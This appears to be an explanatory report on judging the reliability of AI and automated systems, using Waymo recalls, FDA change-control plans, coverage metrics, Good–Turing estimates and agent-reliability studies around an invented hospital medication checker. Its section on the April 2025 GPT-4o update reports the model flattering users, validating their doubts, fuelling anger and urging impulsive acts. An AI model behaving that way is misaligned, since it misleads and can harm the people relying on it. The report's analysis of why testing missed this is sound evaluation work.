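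A repair also changes the system. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus problem in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient to improve safety and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

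In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations are the narrowest available count. The inquiry has not yet reached a finding.

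At least one of the later incidents involved human error. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out, according to the NTSB. A test of the software alone could have shown that the November fix worked but missed this failure, because the remote assistant is also part of the system.

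Some of a system's past record can apply to an updated version if reviewers compare the two versions on the same inputs. Where both give the same answer, the old result still applies, so reviewers need to check only the cases where they disagree. This works well for a medication checker, because its answer on one stored prescription doesn't affect the next. It works less well for a self-driving car, because a different decision changes what happens next, and a replay needs a simulator to estimate that.

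### The FDA's plans for future changes

The maker of a cleared medical device must normally go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI products that improve through retraining, this could mean a new submission for every important update. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get specified changes approved in advance, as part of its application for the device.

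The plan has three parts. The company describes each change it intends to make, such as retraining on new data or supporting another make of scanner. It sets out a protocol for making and testing each change, including the data it will use and the results the updated device must achieve. Finally, it assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and together. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release an update that meets the agreed criteria without another submission. A change outside the plan goes through the normal process, and the device must keep its intended use. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

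These plans require the company to test each update rather than assume it is as reliable as the old version. Because the company fixes the pass mark in advance, it can't lower the mark after disappointing results. But the evidence for an update is only as strong as the agreed test. If the invented hospital's vendor could release a new version after 2,000 cases without a serious error, that test would support an upper bound of 15 serious errors in 10,000 cases, which is 15 times the hospital's limit. A fixed test can also miss an unexpected side effect, as happened with flattery in GPT-4o.

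### Whether the new setting resembles the old one

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the calculation is valid only if future inputs have an identical distribution to past ones, not just a similar one. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode, the software shows technicians its internal data and stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records contain no such cases because leaving maintenance out seemed sensible. If the triggering combination occasionally occurs in a customer's plant, the software will fail there, even though every other input matches the record.

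They also describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any reliance on GPS and assured the assessors that the software didn't depend on it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of trouble-free operation could not have exposed this dependence if a GPS signal had always been present.

Taken literally, the requirement of an identical distribution would rule out almost every record. Ladkin and Littlewood come close to accepting this for complex software. In their example, a client has about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than three times the number needed under the rule of three to support a limit of one failure per 10 million hours. A single run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system receives during that time, including the order and timing.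 The same input will hardly ever occur twice, and they cannot see how the client could show that future use will have the same distribution.

Reviewers can still use an imperfect match if they limit the damage that the differences could do. Suppose the failure rate on familiar cases is p, and a share q of the cases in the new setting are of kinds missing from the record. If the system fails on every unfamiliar case, its overall failure rate will be

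(1 − q)p + q

If p is one in a million and q is one in 1,000, the result is about one in 1,000, so nearly all of the possible risk comes from the unfamiliar cases. Adding to the old record would barely change that figure, but testing the unfamiliar cases or keeping the system away from them could reduce it a great deal.

Waymo's move onto freeways shows the problem. The company began offering freeway rides in late 2025, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, after years of driving passengers on city streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, lists 13 occasions on which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in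 the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

The 13 entries took place on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another. Such clustering makes it unsafe to assume that failures are independent. When many cars run the same software and encounter the same closed road, one weakness can cause several failures at once.

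Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on June 25. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars over two problems, one of which was that cars had entered closed freeway lanes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars' record on city streets was evidence of how they drove there, but it included little or nothing about closed freeway lanes.

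Waymo responded more cautiously to flooding. After an empty car drove slowly into floodwater on a 40 mph road in April 2026, the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooded fast roads. NHTSA's recall report describes this as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one. Narrowing the permitted conditions makes future driving more like the driving in the past record, and a company can do it before it has a proven repair.

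### What the hospital's pilot is still worth

The invented hospital's pilot covered 10,000 cases without a serious error, but it used the previous version at another hospital. As it stands, none of those cases should count towards the 30,000 the hospital needs. But the pilot is a reasonable basis for a trial in which a pharmacist still checks every prescription. A checker that made one serious error in 1,000 cases would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing the pilot without one. If staff were watching for errors, a failure rate that high is therefore very unlikely for the previous version at the other hospital.

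The hospital can use more of the record by testing each doubtful premise separately. It could first ask how staff in the pilot looked for errors, and whether anyone rechecked a random sample of the prescriptions that the system had passed. It should also ask how many patients the pilot covered. If the 10,000 cases were repeat prescriptions for 2,500 people, a cautious reviewer might count only 2,500 cases, which would raise the upper bound from 3 to 12 in 10,000.

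The vendor could then run the pilot's prescriptions through the new version. If the two versions disagreed on 200 prescriptions, pharmacists could review those in about 17 hours, at five minutes each. If the pharmacists found no serious errors, the hospital could treat the pilot as a record of how the new version performs on the other hospital's patients.

To apply that record to its own patients, the hospital would need to compare its prescriptions with the pilot's. Suppose 90% are of kinds that were common in the pilot, and the other 10% are for chemotherapy or newborns, which the pilot hospital did not handle. The pilot could then count as up to 10,000 clean cases for the familiar 90%, after adjusting for differences in how often each kind occurs. The hospital would still need another 20,000 clean cases of the familiar kinds to meet its limit. Chemotherapy and newborn prescriptions would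 need a separate test, and until then pharmacists should keep checking them without relying on the system.

Sometimes nobody can rerun the old cases, perhaps because the other hospital has deleted them. Salako and Zhao describe earlier research on using an old record when there is separate evidence that the new system, or the old system in a new place, is no worse. A simple version of the calculation adds the doubts about each claim. If reviewers are 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is at least as reliable in its new setting, the doubts add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets the limit. Reviewers need evidence for the 90%, such as a description of exactly what changed and tests aimed at those changes. A vendor's assurance that the update was minor would not be enough, since Waymo's August release changed only the predictions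 used by the feature that caused the trouble, not the feature itself.

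## How much of real use the tests cover

The hypothetical hospital's pilot included no chemotherapy or newborn prescriptions, so its 10,000 cases covered only part of the work the hospital wants the checker to do. To express coverage as a percentage, evaluators have to list what to count, and different lists can give very different percentages for the same tests.

### Coverage of what

Testers commonly use five kinds of list.

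| What the tests should cover | How to compute the percentage | What 100% still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The system's internals | Lines of code, branches or artificial neurons that the tests activate, divided by the total | Rules that nobody wrote or that the model never learned |
| Combinations of input conditions | Combinations of two, three or more conditions in the tests, divided by all possible combinations of that size | Failures that need a larger combination or an unlisted condition |
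| Scenarios within the intended operating conditions | Scenarios with at least one test, divided by all listed scenarios | Variations within a scenario, and unlisted scenarios |
| Groups of people | Groups with at least one test case, divided by all listed groups | Failures too rare to show up in a small group's few cases |
| Listed hazards | Hazards with at least one test, divided by all listed hazards | Hazards that nobody thought of |

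Developers of driverless cars usually derive their test scenarios from a description of the roads, speeds, weather and times of day they designed the system for. One entry in the list of scenarios can include many different situations. For example, a test in which the car approaches from behind is enough to cover an entry for "stopped school bus", but it doesn't test what happened in Atlanta, where a Waymo came out of a side street and passed a school bus.

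Engineers often list hazards using a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. A team asks what would happen if each signal between parts of the system came too late, had the wrong value or never came. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to an underwater inspection robot and finds that a wrong answer from its object detector could make the robot navigate erratically or collide with the equipment it is inspecting.

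Some testers combine several kinds of coverage into one score. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, uses the geometric mean of five percentages, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. One of the five is the percentage of the intended language models that the agent has been tested with. An agent designed for ten models but tested with only one would get 10% on this measure. If the other four percentages were all 100%, the overall score would be 63%. Reviewers couldn't tell from that score that nine of the ten models were untested, so they should ask for the separate percentages.

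### Code and neurons

Coverage began as a way to judge tests of hand-written programs. *Autonomous Systems*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding version that life-critical aviation software has to meet. The tests must make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take every possible outcome. They must also show that each condition can change the decision independently. Suppose a program raises an alarm if a dose is high and the patient has weak kidneys. It would need one test with both conditions, one with only the high dose and one with only the weak kidneys. NIST reports that this work typically takes 85% to 90% or more of the software development budget. Tests can still reach 100% coverage when the program lacks an important rule, because coverage measures only the code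 that was written.

This kind of coverage doesn't suit neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. The same few lines of code process every input, so a handful of tests can run all of them. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit of the network that turns its inputs into a single number. Neuron coverage is

(neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

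where t is a threshold the tester chooses. If four of a network's six neurons exceed 0 and one exceeds 0.75, coverage is 67% at the lower threshold and 17% at the higher one. The result also depends on the network. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of one network's neurons, 76.4% of another's and 83.6% of a third's.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether tests with higher coverage, meaning they activate more of a network's neurons, find more faults. The researchers used adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a network gets it wrong, and added a term that favoured changes activating more neurons. This produced 2,095 sets of 100 images. For each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they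 compared the sets' coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 comparisons showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. As the researchers raised the weight on coverage from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but weaker evidence about tests not designed to raise coverage, because the term added to raise it competed with the attack's main purpose. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not go as far as calling the measure useless. But some earlier results in its favour were also doubtful. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage tests had probably found faults because their makers were searching for adversarial examples,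 and that coverage had contributed little.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated these two effects in language models. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered versions that made the model fail or 5,000 that didn't. In one question, misspelling "How" as "Htow" was harmless, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" led to a wrong answer. The inputs that caused failures increased coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. Coverage was a better sign of variety, tracking the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and their balance across categories in 30.

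Newer measures have other problems. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) studied a 2023 measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. The measure has no maximum, so 100% coverage is undefined, and its value could drop by up to 10.42% when the same images arrived in a different order.

Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults found, because a test of only tricky cases may expose many faults yet leave most ordinary use untested. This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of breadth, but there is little evidence that neuron coverage varies with failures, as a reliability proxy must.

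### Combinations of conditions

A reviewer who learns little from a network's internals can look at the range of inputs instead. The usual approach is to list conditions that might affect the system, then count how many combinations of them the tests include. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage for combinations of t conditions as

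(t-way combinations of values in the tests) / (all possible t-way combinations)

Suppose the hospital's reviewers care about three yes-or-no conditions and run four tests.

| Test | Kidney disease | Over 80 | Drug given by drip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The three conditions form three pairs, each with four possible combinations of values. The tests include all 12 of these combinations, so coverage of pairs is 100%. But the tests include only four of the eight possible combinations of all three conditions. If the checker fails only for patients over 80 who have kidney disease and receive the drug by drip, it will pass every test.

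Coverage also depends on how it is counted. Without test 4, the remaining three tests would include 9 of the 12 pairs of values, or 75%. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes a stricter measure, the share of pairs of conditions for which the tests include every combination of values. By this measure the three tests would score zero, because each pair of conditions would lack one combination.

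Kuhn and colleagues describe a set of 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had chosen the tests by careful judgement, without trying to cover combinations. The tests fully covered 82% of the pairs of variables, leaving about 600 not fully covered. Testing every combination of settings would have been impossible, since there are about 2 × 10^25.

Most of the software failures NIST examined involved one or two conditions, and progressively fewer involved three or more, a pattern it calls the interaction rule. NIST says nearly all failures involve no more than six. If this holds for a given system, testing every six-way combination of conditions is almost as good as testing everything, but testing every pair is not. NIST gives the example of a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its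 angle to the car.

The rule comes largely from conventional software and may not hold as well for neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combination testing assumes most failures need only a few changes to the input, and that it is still hard to predict how a network will behave when many things change at once. Some evidence from automated driving is encouraging. In a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa, summarized by NIST, tests covering combinations of three conditions found every type of fault on the researchers' list. Random testing and a search-based method did not do so in every experiment.

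The guarantee also depends on what the tester counts as one condition, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. For example, a tester might have five kinds of alteration for the image and five for the question, each at three strengths. If each combination of kind and strength counts as one condition, there are 15 for the image and 15 for the question, and covering every pair takes 225 tests. If kind and strength count as separate conditions, as few as 25 tests can also give 100% pair coverage.

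The hospital could make its list less arbitrary by taking the combinations from its own records. *Systematic Training and Testing* defines a measure for this, the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. If the hospital's records contain 8,000 different drug pairs and the vendor's tests include 6,000 of them, 25% are untested. Those 2,000 pairs might account for 1% of prescriptions or 20%, so the hospital also needs to know how often each occurs.

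### Estimating reliability in parts

Dong and colleagues use those frequencies to estimate reliability. They divide the possible inputs into cells, each containing similar cases, and add up the cells' contributions to the failure rate:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

λ is the overall failure rate, Opᵢ is the share of real use that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell. The shares together make up the operational profile. For the hospital, the calculation might look like this, again with invented numbers.

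| Kind of patient | Share of cases | Serious errors per 10,000 cases of this kind | Contribution to errors per 10,000 cases overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | 94.9% | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Adults with kidney disease | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Transplant patients | 0.1% | Untested | 0 to 10 |

The tests cover 99.9% of use, and the tested cells contribute 0.29 serious errors per 10,000 cases, well below the hospital's limit of one. Transplant patients make up the untested 0.1%. If the checker fails on all of them, the total will be 10.29 per 10,000, about ten times the limit, and they will account for 97% of the serious errors.

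A short test could rule that out. If the other two rates are right, the total stays within the limit as long as the checker makes serious errors on fewer than about 7% of transplant cases. By the rule of three, 42 transplant cases without a serious error would show this with 95% confidence. A random sample would need about 42,000 prescriptions to include 42 from transplant patients, so the hospital should select transplant cases deliberately and then weight the result by their share of use.

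Dong and colleagues demonstrated their method on a model that classifies points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate across the cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it in use raised the average to 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

The two numbers for each cell are hard to estimate. The researchers assume that their data represents real use, but acknowledge that it may not, because developers often balance training sets across categories. Many cells also contain no labelled examples. For those, the method treats the model's own most frequent answer as correct, so a model that was consistently wrong in such a cell would appear to make no errors there. This may partly explain why the estimate of 0.49% was so far below the model's 1.8% error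 rate on test data. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model is robust to small changes in its inputs.

Photographs would need far too many cells to check them all, so the researchers compress each image into a few features and test a sample of cells. The hospital would probably do better to have its pharmacists define a few dozen cells, since they can say what the right answer is in each.

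### When every group must meet the limit

In the invented example, the hospital could meet its overall limit even if the checker made a serious error in one in 15 transplant cases. The hospital might therefore require the checker to meet the limit for each patient group.

Testing each patient group separately takes far more cases. To be 95% confident about each group on its own, the hospital would need 30,000 clean cases per group, or 300,000 for ten groups. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, it could divide the 5% of doubt equally among them. Each group would then need 99.5% confidence, which takes about 53,000 clean cases, or 530,000 in all. If the hospital handles 10,000 cases a month and only ten are for transplant patients, it would take 250 years to see even 30,000 transplant cases.

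An ordinary test set can include every group and still provide little evidence about the small ones. The table shows what the vendor's 2,000 test cases could establish about groups of different sizes if the checker got every case in a group right.

| Group's share of the test | Number of cases | Upper bound on the group's error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 100 | 3% |
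| 1% | 20 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 78% |

The hospital could pool stored cases with other hospitals, or deliberately include more cases from small groups. It could also merge groups, but only if it has good reason to think the checker handles them the same way. If none of this produces enough cases for a group, pharmacists should keep checking that group's prescriptions themselves.

### Kinds of case the tests have not seen

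Every method so far relies on somebody's list, and real use may include kinds of case that are not on it. The Good–Turing estimate uses the test cases themselves to judge how common those are. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If reviewers draw n cases at random from real use, and s kinds of case appear exactly once, the chance that the next case is of a kind they haven't seen is about

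s/n

We can see why by removing one of the n cases at random. There is an s/n chance that none of the other n − 1 cases is of the same kind. On average, s/n is therefore the chance of meeting a new kind after n − 1 cases. After n cases the true chance is slightly lower, because another case can only add to the kinds already seen.

In the hospital's file, 40 kinds of case appear exactly once among 2,000 test cases. If the vendor drew the tests at random from real use, the chance that the next case will be of an untested kind is about 40/2,000, or 2%. At 10,000 cases a month, that would be about 200 cases. The checker may handle many of them correctly, but 2% is 200 times the hospital's limit on serious errors. To stay within that limit, the checker could make serious errors on at most one in 200 of these cases, even if it made none on the rest.

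Software testers use the same estimate to decide when to stop. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Marcel Böhme applies it to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of generated inputs. If a fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. That bound applies to inputs the fuzzer generates, which may be very different from those the software receives in real use.

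Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to users who try software before its release. They count each encounter with a defect as a case and each distinct defect as a kind. They recommend testing until s/n is below the risk the developer will tolerate.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because s/n is an upper bound only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the runs. A reviewer should therefore add a margin for chance. The hospital's count of 40 could easily have been 30 or 50, which would have given an estimate of 1.5% or 2.5%.

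The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every patient's exact list of drugs and doses is its own kind, nearly every test case will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the only kinds are "adult" and "child", it will be zero. The hospital should ask how the vendor sorted the cases, and whether cases of the same kind test the same ability.

A test sample can easily fail to be random. If the vendor's engineers took one example of each rare interaction from a drug manual, the 40 would reflect their choices and provide no evidence about real use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public bug databases are similarly unsuitable because people usually report a defect only once, however many users encounter it. They suggest automatic crash reports instead. They have tested their approach only on simulated data, and it gives a cosmetic glitch the same weight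 as a crash.

Fixing a defect can also make the estimate outdated. Suppose a login fault stops 30% of trial users. Once the developer repairs it, those users will reach parts of the program they never got to test, and the old value of s/n doesn't include whatever they find there.

### The hazard that no test measured in GPT-4o

A company may have no test even for a hazard it knows about. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

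OpenAI checked updates in several ways. Automated evaluations measured performance in areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to the model. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, but also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users then tried the update, and the company looked at their ratings and how they used it.

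OpenAI had not specifically asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The testers sensed that something was slightly off, but the evaluations and the trial had good results, and the company chose to release the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. If OpenAI had tried to match each of its rules to a release test, it would have found the gap.

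The trial was a poor substitute for the missing test. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, so flattery could have improved the model's results in both training and the trial. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have detected flattery any better.

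The update also combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

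OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. The new tests cover a hazard OpenAI already knows about, but its commitment to block a launch over testers' concerns, even when the measurements look good, is more useful for hazards nobody has listed. An experienced tester can notice strange behavior before anyone has designed a test for it, although acting on such impressions will sometimes delay an update that was fine.

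## Whether test scores predict reliable performance

OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it. But even a test that covers all the right subjects can be weak evidence of reliability. In the hypothetical hospital example, the vendor reports that its medication checker got 98% of 2,000 held-out cases right. Even if those cases match the hospital's prescriptions in kind and proportion, the reviewers still have to work out what that score implies about the checker's behaviour in use.

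### Two checkers with the same score

Two checkers can both score 98% but fail in different ways. Checker A always fails the same 2% of cases and gets the rest right, while Checker B has a 2% chance of failing on any case each time it runs. A single run of the test isn't enough to tell them apart.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a single run | 98% | 98% |
| Cases it gets right five times out of five | 98% | 90% |
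| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.92 |
| Score if the majority of three runs decides | 98% | 99.9% |
| Patients with a monthly prescription who get at least one wrong answer in a year | 2% | 22% |

The second row shows pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. For checker B it is 0.98^5. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can easily pick out a right answer from several attempts, but a service that answers each customer once should be judged by pass^k.

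Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the system's success rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Neither checker is better for every purpose. Running checker B three times and taking the majority answer would cut its errors from one in 50 to about one in 840, as long as the runs fail independently. Repeated runs wouldn't reduce checker A's errors, but pharmacists could learn which cases it fails and handle those themselves. The hospital can find out which kind it has by asking the vendor to run the 2,000 cases five times. Checker A would fail the same 40 cases every time, while checker B would fail about 190 cases at least once and almost certainly none all five times.

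### Reliability measures for AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The ranges below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's scores.

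| Dimension | What the metrics capture | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | 0.43 to 0.84 |
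| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | 0.77 to 1.00 |

One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with five rewordings of each task, a 20% chance of a simulated fault in each tool call, and changes to the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. For most models without extended reasoning, the team could turn off the deliberate randomness in how the model picks words. Results still varied between runs because of effects such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is.

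Accuracy ranged from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest. Overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought small gains in reliability. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

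Calling the gain in reliability "small" is partly a judgement, since nobody knows how many points of accuracy a 0.1 rise in reliability should equal. The reliability scores also depend more on accuracy than the researchers intended. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, and can raise the score just by solving more tasks. From the least to the most accurate agent, predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.81, while consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97. Most of the gain in reliability may therefore be accuracy counted a second time, which if anything supports the team's conclusion.

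Some of the individual scores are more useful to a buyer than the average. The most accurate agent was nearly useless at flagging its own mistakes. When one task it had solved was compared with one it had failed, its confidence was higher for the solved task only 54% of the time, and chance would give 50%. A customer service department couldn't use those confidence ratings to decide which answers a person should check. Consistency is useful only if the agent is also accurate. The least accurate agent had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is scored as very consistent.

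Most agents handled broken tools well, but rewording the instructions cut accuracy by 4% to 24% of its original level. With a 24% drop, an agent that solved 60% of tasks as first written would solve about 46% when customers phrased the requests differently.

Larger models tended to be better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs differ more. Models with extended reasoning were generally more reliable than those without, though here too reliability rose more slowly than accuracy.

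The study has clear limits, many of which it acknowledges. It used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another language model judged the safety violations. The study also notes that it does not measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, because a general-purpose agent has no fixed operational profile. None of its twelve scores is a failure rate. The hospital has a narrower task, so it can estimate its failure rate directly.

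In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in principle that accuracy could become high enough for other aspects of reliability not to matter, since a system that never fails is also perfectly consistent. But they think agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. The hospital's limit on serious errors corresponds to 99.99%. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection from their early results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years.

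### Easy questions, asked again and again

Later models come much closer to that level of accuracy on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three versions that change details but need the same skill.

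Every model answered every question six times. The researchers estimated pass^4 for each question as the share of the 15 possible sets of four attempts in which every answer was right. A single wrong answer leaves only 5 of the 15 sets with every answer right, so the score for that question drops to one third. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers in a row. The table shows five of the models.

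| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on four attempts at one question | Right on all 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has almost the same single-attempt score as the hospital's checker, and it behaves like checker A. Over four attempts, checker A would stay at 98% and checker B would drop to 92%. Astra fell only from 97.8% to 97.5%, because it nearly always got the same 2% of questions wrong. Those questions appear to be spread over about ten families, and one wrong answer is enough to fail a family. Weaker models failed some questions every time and others only sometimes. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family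 score came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues argue that models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because the leading models solved at least one question in nearly every family. This is a lenient test of ability. A model passes if it always answers three versions correctly and never answers the fourth correctly, even though it may well be unable to do the fourth. Calling most of the best model's remaining errors "inconsistent" is misleading.

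Reliability also depends on how much a model reasons before answering. On its lowest reasoning setting, Astra still got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts, the same as on its highest setting. But its score for four right answers in a row fell to 90.7%, and its family score fell to 74.3%. A claim of readiness should therefore name the reasoning setting along with the version, since a company that lowers the setting to save money changes the system. Extra reasoning helped far less on visual tasks. Between its low and high settings, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

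Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so these results are more worrying for a checker that reads photographed labels than for one that works from typed records. Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers. A hospital that bought a second model to check the first might find that both miss the same errors.

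The failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. Everyday questions of similar difficulty should give better results, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of several older models had got it wrong. People working alone and without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, and 12 of the 18 models beat that figure on a single attempt at the full set. No one person was asked to answer a whole family of questions four times, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's 92.4%.

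### From half the time to nearly always

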